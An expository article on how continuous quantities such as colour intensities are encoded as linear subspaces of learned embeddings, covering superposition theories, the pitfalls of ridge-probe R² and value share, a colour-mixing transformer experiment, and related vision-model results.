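# Continuous values as linear subspaces of learned embeddings, and what ridge-probe R² says about them

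## Embeddings, value subspaces and superposition

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network learns and uses in place of a symbol. Language models and many other networks split their input into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary (a word, part of a word, a digit, a colour code), and look up one embedding for each. The numbers usually start random, and training adjusts them, along with the network's other weights, until the network does its task well.

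Some tokens stand for quantities. Sixteen tokens might stand for sixteen levels of red, which have an order and distances between them, but the network receives each token only as an arbitrary index. Training can still arrange the embeddings so that a weighted sum of their coordinates recovers the quantity. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) lists numbers, time, space, colour and emotion among the continuous concepts whose geometry researchers have studied inside networks. The usual test for such a weighted sum is a ridge regression from the embeddings to the quantity, scored by R². This score is simple to compute but easily misread, partly because "the network represents red linearly" can mean several different things.

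### Sixteen reds in two dimensions

A network passes its embeddings through a stack of layers, and the vectors at the deeper layers are called hidden states. The hidden state for "red" depends on context, so it differs between a sentence about wine and one about traffic lights, while the embedding of "red" is the same in both. A direction is a way to move through the space of vectors, such as three across for every four up. A subspace is the set of points one can reach from the origin by moving along a few chosen directions, so one direction gives a line and two give a plane. Variance is the average squared distance of the points from their mean.

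A linear readout multiplies each coordinate of a vector by a fixed weight and adds the results, sometimes with a constant. Language models use a linear readout to score each possible next token. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the probability of token y after context x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the vector the network computes for the context and γ(y) is the token's weight vector.

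Now number the red tokens from 0 to 15, evenly spaced from no red to full red, so that level 12 has an intensity of 12/15, or 0.8. Write the embedding of token i as

e_i = c + A v_i + r_i

Here c is the mean of the sixteen embeddings. v_i is the token's red intensity minus the average intensity, so it runs from −0.5 to 0.5. A is the shift in the embedding for one full unit of red, and A v_i is the value component. With red alone, A is a single vector, and the value subspace is the line along it. With red, green and blue together, A is a matrix with three columns, v_i has three entries, and the value subspace has three dimensions. The identity remainder, r_i, is what is left of the embedding after subtracting c and A v_i, and it sets a token apart from the others.

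The numbers that follow are an invented illustration, not measurements of any network. Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates, that c = (2, 1) and that A = (3, 4). Let the remainder be (1.6, −1.2) for levels 0, 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 12 and 15, and the opposite, (−1.6, 1.2), for the other eight. This pattern averages to zero and has no correlation with the red level. Four of the sixteen tokens then look like this:

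| Level | Red intensity | v_i | A v_i | r_i | e_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | (−0.9, −1.2) | (1.6, −1.2) | (2.7, −1.4) |
| 6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | (−0.3, −0.4) | (−1.6, 1.2) | (0.1, 1.8) |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | (0.3, 0.4) | (−1.6, 1.2) | (0.7, 2.6) |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.3 | (0.9, 1.2) | (1.6, −1.2) | (4.5, 1.0) |

With the two coordinates written as x and y, the readout 0.12x + 0.16y + 0.1 gives the red intensity of every token exactly. For level 12, it gives 0.54 + 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.8. The remainder doesn't affect the readout because it is perpendicular to the weights: 0.12 × 1.6 − 0.16 × 1.2 = 0.

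A plot of the sixteen points would not suggest an ordered scale of red, though. The points form two parallel rows, and level 12 lies 3 units from level 3 but about 4.1 units from level 9. The variance of the value component is 2.36 and that of the remainder is 4, so the value share, the fraction of the total variance that the value component accounts for, is 37%. (Two dimensions leave room only for a crude remainder, which here sorts the tokens into two groups of eight. With hundreds of dimensions, every token can have a remainder of its own.)

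We can write any set of embeddings, even sixteen random vectors, in this form by taking the mean, fitting A by least squares, and assigning the remainder to r_i. The equation therefore places no constraint on the embeddings without further claims about its terms.

### Decodable, linear, dominant

Saying that a network represents red linearly may mean that red is linearly decodable, so that a readout with some weights w recovers it, with w·A = 1 and w·r_i close to zero for every token. It may instead mean that red varies along a linear subspace, so that equal steps of red shift the embedding by equal amounts in one direction and the remainder has no further trend in red. A stronger reading is that red dominates the geometry, so that the value share is large and red is the first pattern visible in a plot of the embeddings.

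Dominance implies the other two properties, at least approximately. For example, if the value share is 90%, a readout along A has a mean squared error of at most one ninth of the value's variance, and the remainder is too small to bend the line much. Small changes to the example show that there are no other implications among the listed properties.

If the sixteen tokens lie on a parabola, with embeddings (v, 4v²), the red value can be decoded perfectly from the first coordinate, but the embedding no longer moves along a line as red changes. The midpoint of the embeddings for levels 0 and 15 is (0, 1), while levels 7 and 8, the middle reds, are almost at (0, 0).

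If A is again (3, 4) and the remainders are turned to lie along it, as plus or minus (1.2, 1.6), red still shifts the embedding by equal steps in one direction. But all sixteen points now lie on a single line, with level 3 further along it than level 14, so no choice of weights can put them back in order.

Finally, if the remainders stay at right angles to A but become five times as long, the same readout is still exact for every token, and the value share falls to about 2%.

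Trained networks also show this last pattern. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was on, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs, and its final layer obtained both answers from the last hidden layer by the same kind of linear classification. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the hidden states each answer explained, by regressing the hidden states on the answers, the reverse of the usual direction. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports over 50% for the easy answer and around 5% for the hard one. When the network was trained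 on the hard question first, the gap narrowed, but the easy answer still explained more. The experiment used hidden states and yes-or-no features rather than embeddings and a continuous value, but the same point applies to both cases, that a signal can account for little of the variance and still give the network all the information it needs.

A probe is a small model, such as a linear readout, that researchers fit to predict a known property of the inputs from a network's embeddings or hidden states. They use probes because the directions inside a trained network have no labels. If a linear readout also predicts the property for items it was not fitted on, this is evidence that the vectors encode the property in a simple form.

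That is evidence only of decodability. It does not show that training put the information there. In the experiment with the two questions, a linear readout recovered the easy answer with at least 98% accuracy from an untrained network.

The word "direction" can refer to either a probe's weights or the shift A, and the two can point different ways. They happen to align in the example, where the weights (0.12, 0.16) are A divided by 25. If we double the first coordinate of every embedding, A becomes (6, 4) and the weights that recover red become (0.06, 0.16), about 36 degrees away from A. The value share drops from 37% to 30%, although red is exactly as decodable as before.

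Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state the general rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that displacements and probe weights are different kinds of object and transform differently when the coordinates change. Any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves decodability and straight lines, but it can change lengths, angles and shares of variance. It can also change a ridge penalty, which depends on the length of the weights. The coordinates are partly arbitrary. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying such a change to word embeddings and reversing it in the weights that follow gives an identical model. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different value shares.

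### Many features in one vector

So far we have considered only one value, red, but the linear representation hypothesis concerns everything a vector represents at once. Its best-known early evidence came from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

In its simplest form, the hypothesis deals with features that are either present or absent, such as whether a text mentions a cat. Each feature i has a direction W_i in the space, and the vector for an input is the sum x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + …, where x_i is zero if feature i is absent. The features may be complicated functions of the input, but the vector must be a linear function of the features.

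Superposition means storing more features in a sum of feature directions than the space has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly at right angles, a readout for one feature picks up a little of any other feature that is present. This interference is tolerable if few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks.

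Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give one of the newest formal versions. They postulate a very long list of directions, of which each input uses at most K, and add a condition on the directions that makes the features recoverable from the vector. If the inputs are varied enough, the list is unique among efficient ones, in the sense that any shorter list that still describes every vector exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. To test the idea, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a vector from a few entries in a learned list of directions. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. This is encouraging for the theory, which predicts stable lists, but it doesn't prove the postulate.

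A linear readout cannot always recover features that have been added together. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation (the vector is a weighted sum of feature directions) from linear accessibility (a linear probe recovers each feature to within a small error), and they measure the gap between the two. For m features, of which at most k are active at once, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if any decoding method is allowed. If the decoder must be linear, the number of dimensions has to grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k), and on the order of k² log m is enough. Each additional active feature therefore requires many more dimensions when the decoder is linear. They also show that interference stays low because each feature's direction is nearly at right angles to the *probe* vectors of the other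 features, so the feature directions themselves may lie close together.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 5 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025, and they doubt that all of these papers use it in the same sense. The strong reading, that every feature has a linear direction, has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, whose representations lie on a circle. The weak reading, that some features have one, is nearly impossible to refute.

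Their remedy is to name the model, layer, feature and data each time. The result can depend on the choice of feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. The choice may also matter for red, since a network might arrange its tokens evenly by perceived brightness rather than by the intensity a researcher tests.

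A continuous value does not fit neatly into a scheme where features are either present or absent. If x_red is the intensity of red, it is zero both for a colour with no red and for a word that is not a colour. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 definition, acknowledged that it had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept linearity as the part that matters, meaning that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature makes it more intense. This allows features to have several dimensions.

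Modell's general form makes this room explicit. A concept is now a whole space of possible values: a line for time, say, or a cube for colour. Each concept has its own map φ from values to vectors, and the representation of an input is

x = φ_1(z_1) + φ_2(z_2) + … + φ_m(z_m) + η(ξ)

where z_1 to z_m are the values of the concepts and η(ξ) is the contribution of everything else about the input. Modell calls any such sum superposition, whether or not the features outnumber the dimensions. If every concept is present or absent and each map has one direction, the older formula comes back. But a map may also bend, so that a one-dimensional value traces a curve through several dimensions, and Modell's Manifold Probe is a method for recovering such curves.

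The decomposition of the sixteen embeddings is the special case in which red is the only concept of interest. If φ is straight, c + A v_i contains the whole contribution of red, and r_i contains the rest. If φ bends, r_i contains the bend as well as the token's identity.

Separating the map for red from the effect of token identity takes an extra assumption. Modell assumes that the concept's value and the rest of the input vary independently. Sixteen tokens with one red level each cannot strictly satisfy this, because each level appears with only one version of the rest of the input. A kink at level 9 could come from the map for red or from token 9's identity. One can assume that the map is smooth and attribute the kink to identity, but the sixteen points alone cannot determine which explanation is correct. A palette that also varies green and blue makes the problem easier, because each red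 level then appears in many tokens.

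## How a colour-mixing transformer learns a colour cube

In 2026 Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher in Melbourne, trained small networks on equations such as "red + blue = purple" and found a colour cube in their embeddings. The networks had no access to the colours themselves, so they could learn a token's meaning only from the equations in which it appeared.

The cube was a by-product of another project. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) placed a concept in a chosen direction inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* (2026), a summary of that work, lists transformers, the kind of network behind language models, as the most pressing next step. Fraser's follow-up project, *SCA2*, takes that step, starting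 with ordinary transformers as a baseline. It uses a toy task so that a failure would be easy to interpret. The task is also useful for studying linear codes, because the value of every token is known exactly.

### The equations and the vocabulary

A screen colour is a mix of red, green and blue, each with an intensity between 0 and 1. Six levels per channel give 216 colours, which form a grid of points in a cube with black at one corner and white at the opposite corner. In the experiment that revealed the cube, each colour had its own token, and the network learned to predict the token after the equals sign.

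A transformer keeps one vector for each position in a sequence. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer changes it in two steps. First, an attention step brings in a weighted average of linearly transformed vectors from other positions. Then a feed-forward step applies a nonlinear function to each position's vector separately. Fraser's baseline had four layers and vectors with 64 coordinates. It resembled nGPT, a design that rescales every vector to length 1.

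The mixing rule appears to average each channel. One of Fraser's examples, from a version that also used hex codes, is "orange + #2c7 = #9a4". A hex code here gives red, green and blue as one digit each, with a to f standing for 10 to 15. If orange is #f80, the three averages are 8.5, 10 and 3.5, and rounding halves up gives #9a4. The calculations below assume this rule.

Fraser tried four vocabulary sizes. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the grid size, not measured. The calculations assume that any two colours can be mixed, including a colour with itself, and that each answer is rounded to the nearest level.

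| Levels per channel | Colours | Possible pairs | Largest rounding error in a channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 378 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 2,080 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 216 | 23,436 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 8,390,656 | 0.03 |

Fraser tested networks on pairs of colours they had never seen together, to find out whether they had learned to mix colours or had only memorised their training equations. A network with 216 colours answered almost perfectly, and this size worked best overall. In a later experiment, a network with 27 colours failed on new pairs. Fraser concluded from further analysis that it could not have succeeded, because the grid is too coarse to express the equations properly. For example, mixing no red with half red should give quarter red, but the nearest tokens are both a quarter of the full range away. There are also few pairs from which to learn each colour's position.

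The largest vocabulary has hardly any rounding error, but its neighbouring levels are only 1/15 apart, and each colour appears in a much smaller share of the equations. That may be why it did worse than the 216-colour vocabulary.

### Reading the cube from the embeddings

For each of the 216 colours, Fraser fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of the other 215 and used it to predict the red, green and blue values of the colour left out. Testing on a left-out colour matters because a regression with 64 coordinates and 215 examples can fit much of its data by chance. The predictions formed a recognisable cube when plotted together. Fraser shows this in a figure, with rings for the true positions and dots for the predicted ones, but gives no R² with it.

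The colour was held out only from the probe's training data. The transformer's training had to include all 216 colours, because a token that never appears in an equation keeps its random starting embedding. The result therefore shows that the embeddings share a linear code, but not that the network can place a colour absent from its training.

The figure also shows the probe's output rather than the embeddings themselves, so it would still show a cube if the embeddings formed a stretched or slanted box.

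Fraser works alone, using Anthropic's Claude models to run many of the experiments and draft reports, and has made the code public. Fraser and Wielopolski published the autoencoder work in the proceedings of a 2026 workshop, but the transformer results have not been peer reviewed. The cube comes from one of the first baseline experiments, which Fraser ran to become familiar with the task.

### Why averaging favours a linear code

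A linear code lets the network mix two colours simply by averaging their embeddings. Suppose the embeddings have the form e_i = c + A v_i + r_i, with v_i now holding all three channels, and that an attention step gives the two colours equal weight. If the step's linear transformation leaves the vectors unchanged, the position that predicts the answer receives

(e_i + e_j)/2 = c + A (v_i + v_j)/2 + (r_i + r_j)/2

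The middle term is the value component of the mixture. A single average mixes the colours, and it works equally well for pairs that never appeared in training. As with the sixteen reds, the last term does not affect the readout if the readout's weights are perpendicular to the identity remainders.

The network must then turn this position into a token. If m is the mixture, the right answer is the token k whose value v_k is closest to m. The squared distance between them is

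|m|² − 2 m·v_k + |v_k|²

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the closest colour is the one with the highest score 2 m·v_k − |v_k|². This score is linear in m, so the output layer can compute it. The term −|v_k|² can come from c, which is present in every average. Rescaling the vector to length 1 multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, so the same colour still scores highest.

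For instance, mixing reds of 0.2 and 0.6 gives m = 0.4. With red alone, and with plain intensities in place of centred ones, the scores are:

| Candidate red | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (0.8v − v²) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.2 |

The correct token scores 0.04 higher than each of its two neighbours. A network can raise the correct token's probability by multiplying all the scores by a large number. A factor of 100 would raise it to about 96%.

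So a linear code is enough to solve the task. There is also some pressure towards equal steps in particular. Number the six red levels from 0 to 5 and let f_0 to f_5 be the vectors they contribute. Levels 0 and 4 have the same average as levels 1 and 3, so both pairs need the same answer. The simplest way to get it is to make the sums equal:

f_0 + f_4 = f_1 + f_3

Rearranging gives f_1 − f_0 = f_4 − f_3, so the step from level 0 to level 1 equals the step from level 3 to level 4. Repeating this for every set of pairs with the same average shows that all five steps are equal.

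The same reasoning applies across channels. Red and green have the same average as black and yellow, so f_red − f_black = f_yellow − f_green. Adding full red therefore shifts the embedding by the same vector whether or not green is present, so opposite edges of the cube are parallel.

Rounding loosens these constraints, especially in a small vocabulary. Suppose halves round up, and a network represents each red level as one number, adds the numbers for the two colours being mixed, and picks the answer by the range the sum falls in. With three levels, the middle one could sit anywhere between the other two without causing an error. With six levels, if all but one are evenly spaced, the remaining inner level can move only within a range 30–40% as wide as the full scale. A finer vocabulary therefore constrains the spacing more tightly. Training also favours a clear margin between the correct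 answer and the alternatives, which pushes the levels away from the edges of their permitted ranges.

The equations don't determine the cube's size, angles or orientation, because every average still holds if we stretch, slant or shift all the positions together. Collapsing all the colours to one point would also preserve the averages, but the network could then no longer tell the answers apart. A linear probe can undo the stretching, slanting and shifting, so it is a suitable test for this kind of structure.

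The argument is a reason to expect embeddings that are linear in whatever quantity the task averages. If Fraser's equations had averaged the squares of the intensities, we would expect embeddings linear in those squares, and evenly spaced intensities would be unevenly spaced in the embeddings.

### Curved codes can average too

The step from "same answer" to "equal sums" relied on simplicity. Different sums can also lead to the same answer, so curved codes are still possible.

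Suppose the six reds lie on a quarter of a circle, 18 degrees apart, with embeddings (cos θ, sin θ). The sum of two vectors of equal length points halfway between them, so the sum of the embeddings for reds 0.2 and 0.6, at 18 and 54 degrees, points to 36 degrees, where 0.4 lies. If the output layer uses each token's embedding as the weights for that token, 0.4 gets the highest score. The network then averages correctly using only addition and a linear readout, even though its embeddings lie on a curve.

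Three such arcs, one per channel, would represent all the colours in six dimensions and give every embedding the same length, which suits Fraser's design rather well. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so six reds cannot all have length 1 if they differ only along a line. A straight code has to compensate in other directions. If the value component has length 0.1 for one red and 0.5 for another, and the rest of the embedding is perpendicular to it, the rest must have length 0.995 for the first and 0.866 for the second. An embedding with 64 dimensions has plenty of room for this, so a straight value component is compatible with embeddings on a sphere.

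A linear probe would barely distinguish the two codes. For the six reds on the quarter circle, the best linear fit has a calculated R² of about 0.999, with no points held out. Fraser's figure is therefore good evidence of a nearly linear code, but it doesn't rule out a gentle curve.

The feed-forward steps allow larger departures from a linear code. The embeddings could store red in a strongly curved form, and the first layer could straighten it before a later attention step takes the average. Or the network could carry the identities of the two colours forward and compute the mixture in its nonlinear steps, without averaging vectors. The averaging argument shows that a linear code in the embeddings is an easy solution, and the cube suggests that training produced something close to it. A probe of the embeddings cannot show whether the network mixes colours by averaging along these directions.

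### Colours spelled with several tokens

Fraser considered one token per colour a poor test of a transformer because the geometry is already present in the embeddings, before the first layer. In another experiment, he gave each colour a random but fixed name made of several letters, as in "vsqv + tefq = mnih". The same letter can appear in the names of very different colours, so its embedding cannot represent any one of them, and the network has to combine the letters in its layers. With 216 colours, the network again learned the task well, and a probe could decode the answer's red, green and blue values from the final layer's hidden states, which shows that a network can encode colour linearly even when its embeddings do not.

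The earliest networks in the project took both English colour names and hex codes as input, one character at a time. The larger ones could solve equations in either form, but they could not answer an equation they had not seen with a colour name. Adding translations such as "#f00 = red" to the training data did not help. Fraser first suspected that the hex codes were the problem, but later decided that there were too few named colours to serve as answers.

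When such a network wrote a hex code, probes for the separate channels could decode red first, then green, then blue, each at about the time the network needed it for the next digit. In a later experiment, Fraser trained a network on both named and hex colours but never mixed the two within an equation. The network learned both well, and probes at all depths indicated that it represented a named colour as one concept and a hex colour one channel at a time.

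The form of the answer is a plausible explanation. The first digit of a hex code depends only on red, so the network can compute green and blue later. The first letter or token of a name depends on all three channels, so the network needs all of them at once. Both versions of the task average the same three values, but a cube at a single position is useful only when the answer is a name.

In a variant that mixed the two vocabularies within equations, the network also kept separate representations for them, even though it could add a named colour to a hex colour. So one network can represent the same red in two ways, and there is no reason to expect a probe fitted to one representation to work on the other.

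### Moving red to a chosen direction

The equations don't determine the cube's orientation, so training normally puts red in an arbitrary direction. Fraser found that the baseline's states were nearly perpendicular to every coordinate axis. Sparse Concept Anchoring fixes the direction in advance, with a penalty that pulls labelled examples towards it. In the autoencoders, Fraser and Wielopolski used about 83 labelled examples among 96,064 training samples to draw red to the first coordinate. Removing the component along that coordinate raised the mean squared error for pure red from 0 to 0.28 and left lime and purple unaffected. (Their R² values of 0.99 and 0.98 measure how closely the error followed a colour's similarity to red, in models selected from 60 training runs, and are not probe scores.) For the transformer, Fraser labelled about 0.12% of the equations as containing red, without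 marking which token was red. The pull alone also moved other colours towards the chosen axis, so he added a penalty that pushed all states away from it. Red then lined up with the axis, reddish colours partly lined up, and the rest stayed nearly perpendicular. Accuracy remained within 0.02 of the baseline, and linear probes recovered the cube about as well as before, although Fraser calls that comparison noisy. He preregistered all six anchoring experiments, and several had hypotheses that failed. He has not yet tested whether removing the red direction stops the transformer from mixing reds.

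## Why token identity takes up much of an embedding

The colour cube needs only three of the 64 dimensions in Fraser's embeddings, which leaves plenty of room for the identity remainder, r_i. This remainder can have different causes in the embeddings, which the network uses at its input, and in the output vectors, the weight vectors it uses to score each token at its output. The calculations in this section are illustrations under stated assumptions, not measurements of Fraser's model.

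### A bare cube can only answer with its corners

Suppose the output vector of each of the 216 colours is its position in the cube, with the channels centred so that their levels are −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If the output layer has no bias (no constant added to each token's score), colour k scores h·v_k, where h is the hidden state. The score is a sum of one term per channel, each largest at one end of its channel. If the red entry of h is positive, for example, full red scores higher than every other level of red for any given green and blue levels. So only the 8 corners can rank first without a tie.

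Another 144 colours lie on the edges and faces, and they can at best tie with a corner for the highest score. The 64 colours inside the cube can never have the highest score, unless h is zero and all the scores are equal. For example, the grey with an intensity of 0.6 in every channel gets a probability of only about 0.5% even with the most favourable h, hardly better than the 0.46% from a uniform guess.

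In *Stolen Probability* (2020), Demeter and colleagues proved that a word whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the other words' vectors is always outscored by at least one of them. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In an example with six words in three dimensions, they moved one word from inside the hull to outside by changing only its third coordinate, from 0.5 to 1.5.

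Large models seem to avoid the problem. According to *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), Grivas and colleagues (2022) showed that unreachable words may occur in small recurrent language models but are rare in modern transformers. A check of two more models with the same code found no unreachable words. This makes sense because with hundreds of dimensions, almost every word can stick out of the hull in some direction. The cube is a hard case because it has 216 tokens in only three dimensions.

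### One extra coordinate is enough, but the margin is small

Adding one coordinate, equal to minus half the squared length of v_k, makes every colour reachable. The output vector is then (v_k, −|v_k|²/2). If the hidden state is s(m, 1), where m is the mixture and s is a scale, the score is

s (m·v_k − |v_k|²/2)

Apart from the factor s/2, this is the nearest-colour score from the colour-mixing task, so the colour closest to m scores highest. The extra coordinate bends the flat grid into a dome, so every point is a corner of the convex hull.

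An output layer with biases can store −|v_k|²/2 in the bias instead, so three dimensions are enough. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) uses such biases to show that concepts need only one dimension each, however many levels each concept has, and proves that fewer dimensions are not enough. For example, two dimensions are too few for red, green and blue, because the two extremes of each colour make eight combinations and three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven regions.

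The difference in score between neighbouring colours is small, though. If the mixture falls exactly on colour k, that colour's score exceeds colour j's by s|v_k − v_j|²/2, which is only 0.02s for neighbours 0.2 apart. The odds between two tokens are the exponential of the difference in their scores, so odds of 100 to 1 need a scale s of ln(100)/0.02, or about 230. A colour inside the cube has six such neighbours, so its probability at that scale is about 94%.

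Mixtures that fall halfway between two levels are harder, because the two nearest colours tie. If halves round up, the network can break the ties by adding 0.05 to every channel of the mixture. The smallest lead is then 0.01 per unit of scale, so the scale has to double to about 460.

Output vectors with more directions of their own give larger margins. The table compares three codes for a mixture that falls exactly on a colour inside the cube. In the last two rows, the directions are at right angles to each other, the output vectors have length 1, and the hidden state is s times the correct colour's output vector.

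| Output vectors | Dimensions | Scale for 94% probability | Value share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position and one extra coordinate | 4 | 230 | 98% |
| One direction per level of each channel | 16 | 17 | 20% |
| One direction per colour | 216 | 8 | 1.4% |

Uselis and colleagues analyse the case in the second row, where the readout for a level gives one fixed score when that level is correct and another when it is wrong. They prove that k concepts with n levels each then need at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions, which is 16 for the colours. The third row would need more dimensions than Fraser's model has if the directions had to be at exact right angles, but they don't. With random directions in 64 dimensions, a scale of about 9 would be enough on average.

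Separability therefore requires some remainder, but 2% of the variance can be enough, as the first row shows. The margin is a weaker argument for a large remainder, because a network can also increase the margin by learning a large scale. Separate directions also make mixing harder. The average of two input embeddings contains the remainders of the input colours rather than the answer's, so the network needs a nonlinear step to turn the mixture into the answer's own direction.

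If all the output vectors have length 1, as they may in a model like Fraser's, any colour can get the highest score, because each vector's dot product with itself is larger than its dot product with any other. But if the hidden state also has length 1, all scores lie between −1 and 1. The odds between two colours then could not exceed about 7.4 to 1, so the model would need a multiplier on its scores to produce higher odds.

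### Input embeddings don't need a remainder

The network can mix two colours just by averaging their value components, so it does not need a linear readout that identifies the tokens. If input embeddings still have a large remainder, something other than the arithmetic probably causes it.

Token identity may take up much of an embedding because part of the random initialization survives training. Gradient descent only changes an embedding in directions that affect the loss. Suppose the loss depends on the embedding e_i only through B e_i, where B is a fixed matrix. The gradient for e_i is then Bᵀg for some vector g, and it has no component in the directions that B maps to zero. In those directions, the embedding keeps its random initial values throughout training. In a real network, B changes during training and at first responds to most directions, so we expect only part of the initialization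 to survive.

Even a partial leftover can be large compared with the value component. Suppose the random part has length 1 for every token, training adds a shift of length 1 for a full unit of red, green or blue, and all these parts are at right angles to each other. The value component then has a variance of 0.35 and the random part has a variance of about 1, so the value component makes up 26% of the total variance. If the shifts are half as long, it makes up 8%.

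Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so gradually removes the leftover. At 0.001% per step, 37% of the leftover's length and 14% of its variance would remain after 100,000 steps. But if the network rescales each embedding to length 1, as Fraser's does, weight decay alone cannot remove the leftover, because the rescaling restores the lost length.

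The other likely source is weight sharing. Many language models use the same vectors for input and output to save parameters. Any remainder that helps the output layer distinguish tokens therefore also appears in the input embeddings, even though the first layer does not need it.

It is not clear which explanation applies to the colour-mixing model. In *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, a Manifund funding page for the project, Fraser mentions that the transformer has an output layer for scoring tokens, but not whether that layer shares weights with the embeddings. The public code should show whether it does. To test whether the remainder is left over from initialization, one could save the embeddings before training and check how closely each token's final remainder matches its starting vector.

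Fraser's finding that the hidden states are nearly perpendicular to every coordinate axis also does not show whether tokens have separate directions. The squares of a unit vector's 64 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/8, which corresponds to an angle of 83 degrees from the axis. Even if all 216 colours had the same vector, with every coordinate equal to 1/8, that vector would be 83 degrees from every axis. Testing for separate directions requires comparing the tokens with each other. They cannot all be perpendicular to one another, because the root-mean-square cosine between pairs of 216 vectors in 64 dimensions is at least 0.105.

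### Measuring the value share

The least-squares fit that gives A and the remainders is a regression of the embeddings on the values, the reverse of probing. The value share is the R² of this regression:

value share = 1 − Σ|r_i|² / Σ|e_i − c|²

where both sums run over all tokens.

Random embeddings have an average share of k/(n − 1) on this measure, where k is the number of values and n is the number of tokens. Subtracting the mean leaves each coordinate with n − 1 independent directions to vary in across the tokens, and the regression can fit k of them. The average is 3/215, or 1.4%, for three channels and 216 tokens, and 1/15, or 6.7%, for one value and 16 tokens.

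The number of coordinates affects the spread around this average but not the average itself. With 64 independent random coordinates of equal variance, the standard deviation is about 0.14 percentage points for the 216 colours and 1.1 points for the 16 reds. A value share of 2% would therefore be clear evidence of a value component for the 216 colours but no evidence of one for the 16 reds. The coordinates of real embeddings are rarely independent, so a researcher can estimate the actual spread by shuffling the values among the tokens and repeating the regression many times. The average is still exactly k/(n − 1).

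The usual adjustment for chance multiplies the unexplained fraction by (n − 1)/(n − k − 1). It reduces a measured share of 10% to 8.7% for the colours and to 3.6% for the 16 reds.

The chance level also explains the 1.4% in the table of output codes. If all 216 colours have vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, the three directions of the value component hold exactly 3/215 of the variance, or about 1.4%. The value share is then at chance level, even though a linear readout fitted to all 216 colours recovers their values perfectly.

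### A related R² in vision models

Uselis and colleagues use a similar measure to study compositional generalisation, the ability to recognise familiar parts in new combinations, such as a person on a cat. They prove that, under certain conditions, an image's embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the differences between levels of one concept must be at right angles to those of any other. The proof covers concepts with two levels and readouts trained by gradient descent. It also assumes that retraining a readout on a different valid set of combinations would not change its predictions, an assumption they call an idealisation.

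To see how closely real models match this, they average the embeddings of all images that share a level of a concept, add up the averages for each image's levels, and calculate how much of the embeddings' variance the sums explain. Like the value share, this R² measures how well known properties predict embeddings, but each level has its own vector, and the vectors need not lie on a line. With one direction per level of each channel, the colours would have an R² of 1, compared with a value share of 20%. The chance level is also higher, at 7% (15/215), because six levels in each of three channels leave 15 directions to fit.

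Before calculating R², the researchers project the embeddings onto the directions that their linear readouts use, then whiten them, rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction. They show why with constructed two-dimensional examples. In one, the embeddings hold no information about the second of two concepts, but R² is still 0.991 because the first concept accounts for nearly all the variance. Whitening lowers R² to 0.564, which is roughly the average of the R² values for one direction that the concepts explain almost fully and one that is mostly noise. When the embeddings are an exact sum of a part for each concept, R² is 1 with or without whitening.

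Whitening also makes the value share independent of the choice of coordinates. For the sixteen reds, the share is 50% whether or not we double the first coordinate. But whitening discards the size of the value component. If the 216 colours fill 64 dimensions and a linear readout recovers all three channels perfectly, the whitened share is 3/64, or 4.7%, however large the remainders are. We therefore cannot use the whitened share to measure how much of an embedding token identity takes up.

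Uselis and colleagues tested three families of vision models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, on three sets of images with known concepts. The trained models had R² values of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for the random baseline, and every trained model scored above the baseline on each set. Models with higher scores also tended to recognise more of the concepts in combinations their readouts had not been trained on, but this correlation does not show that the additive structure caused the better recognition.

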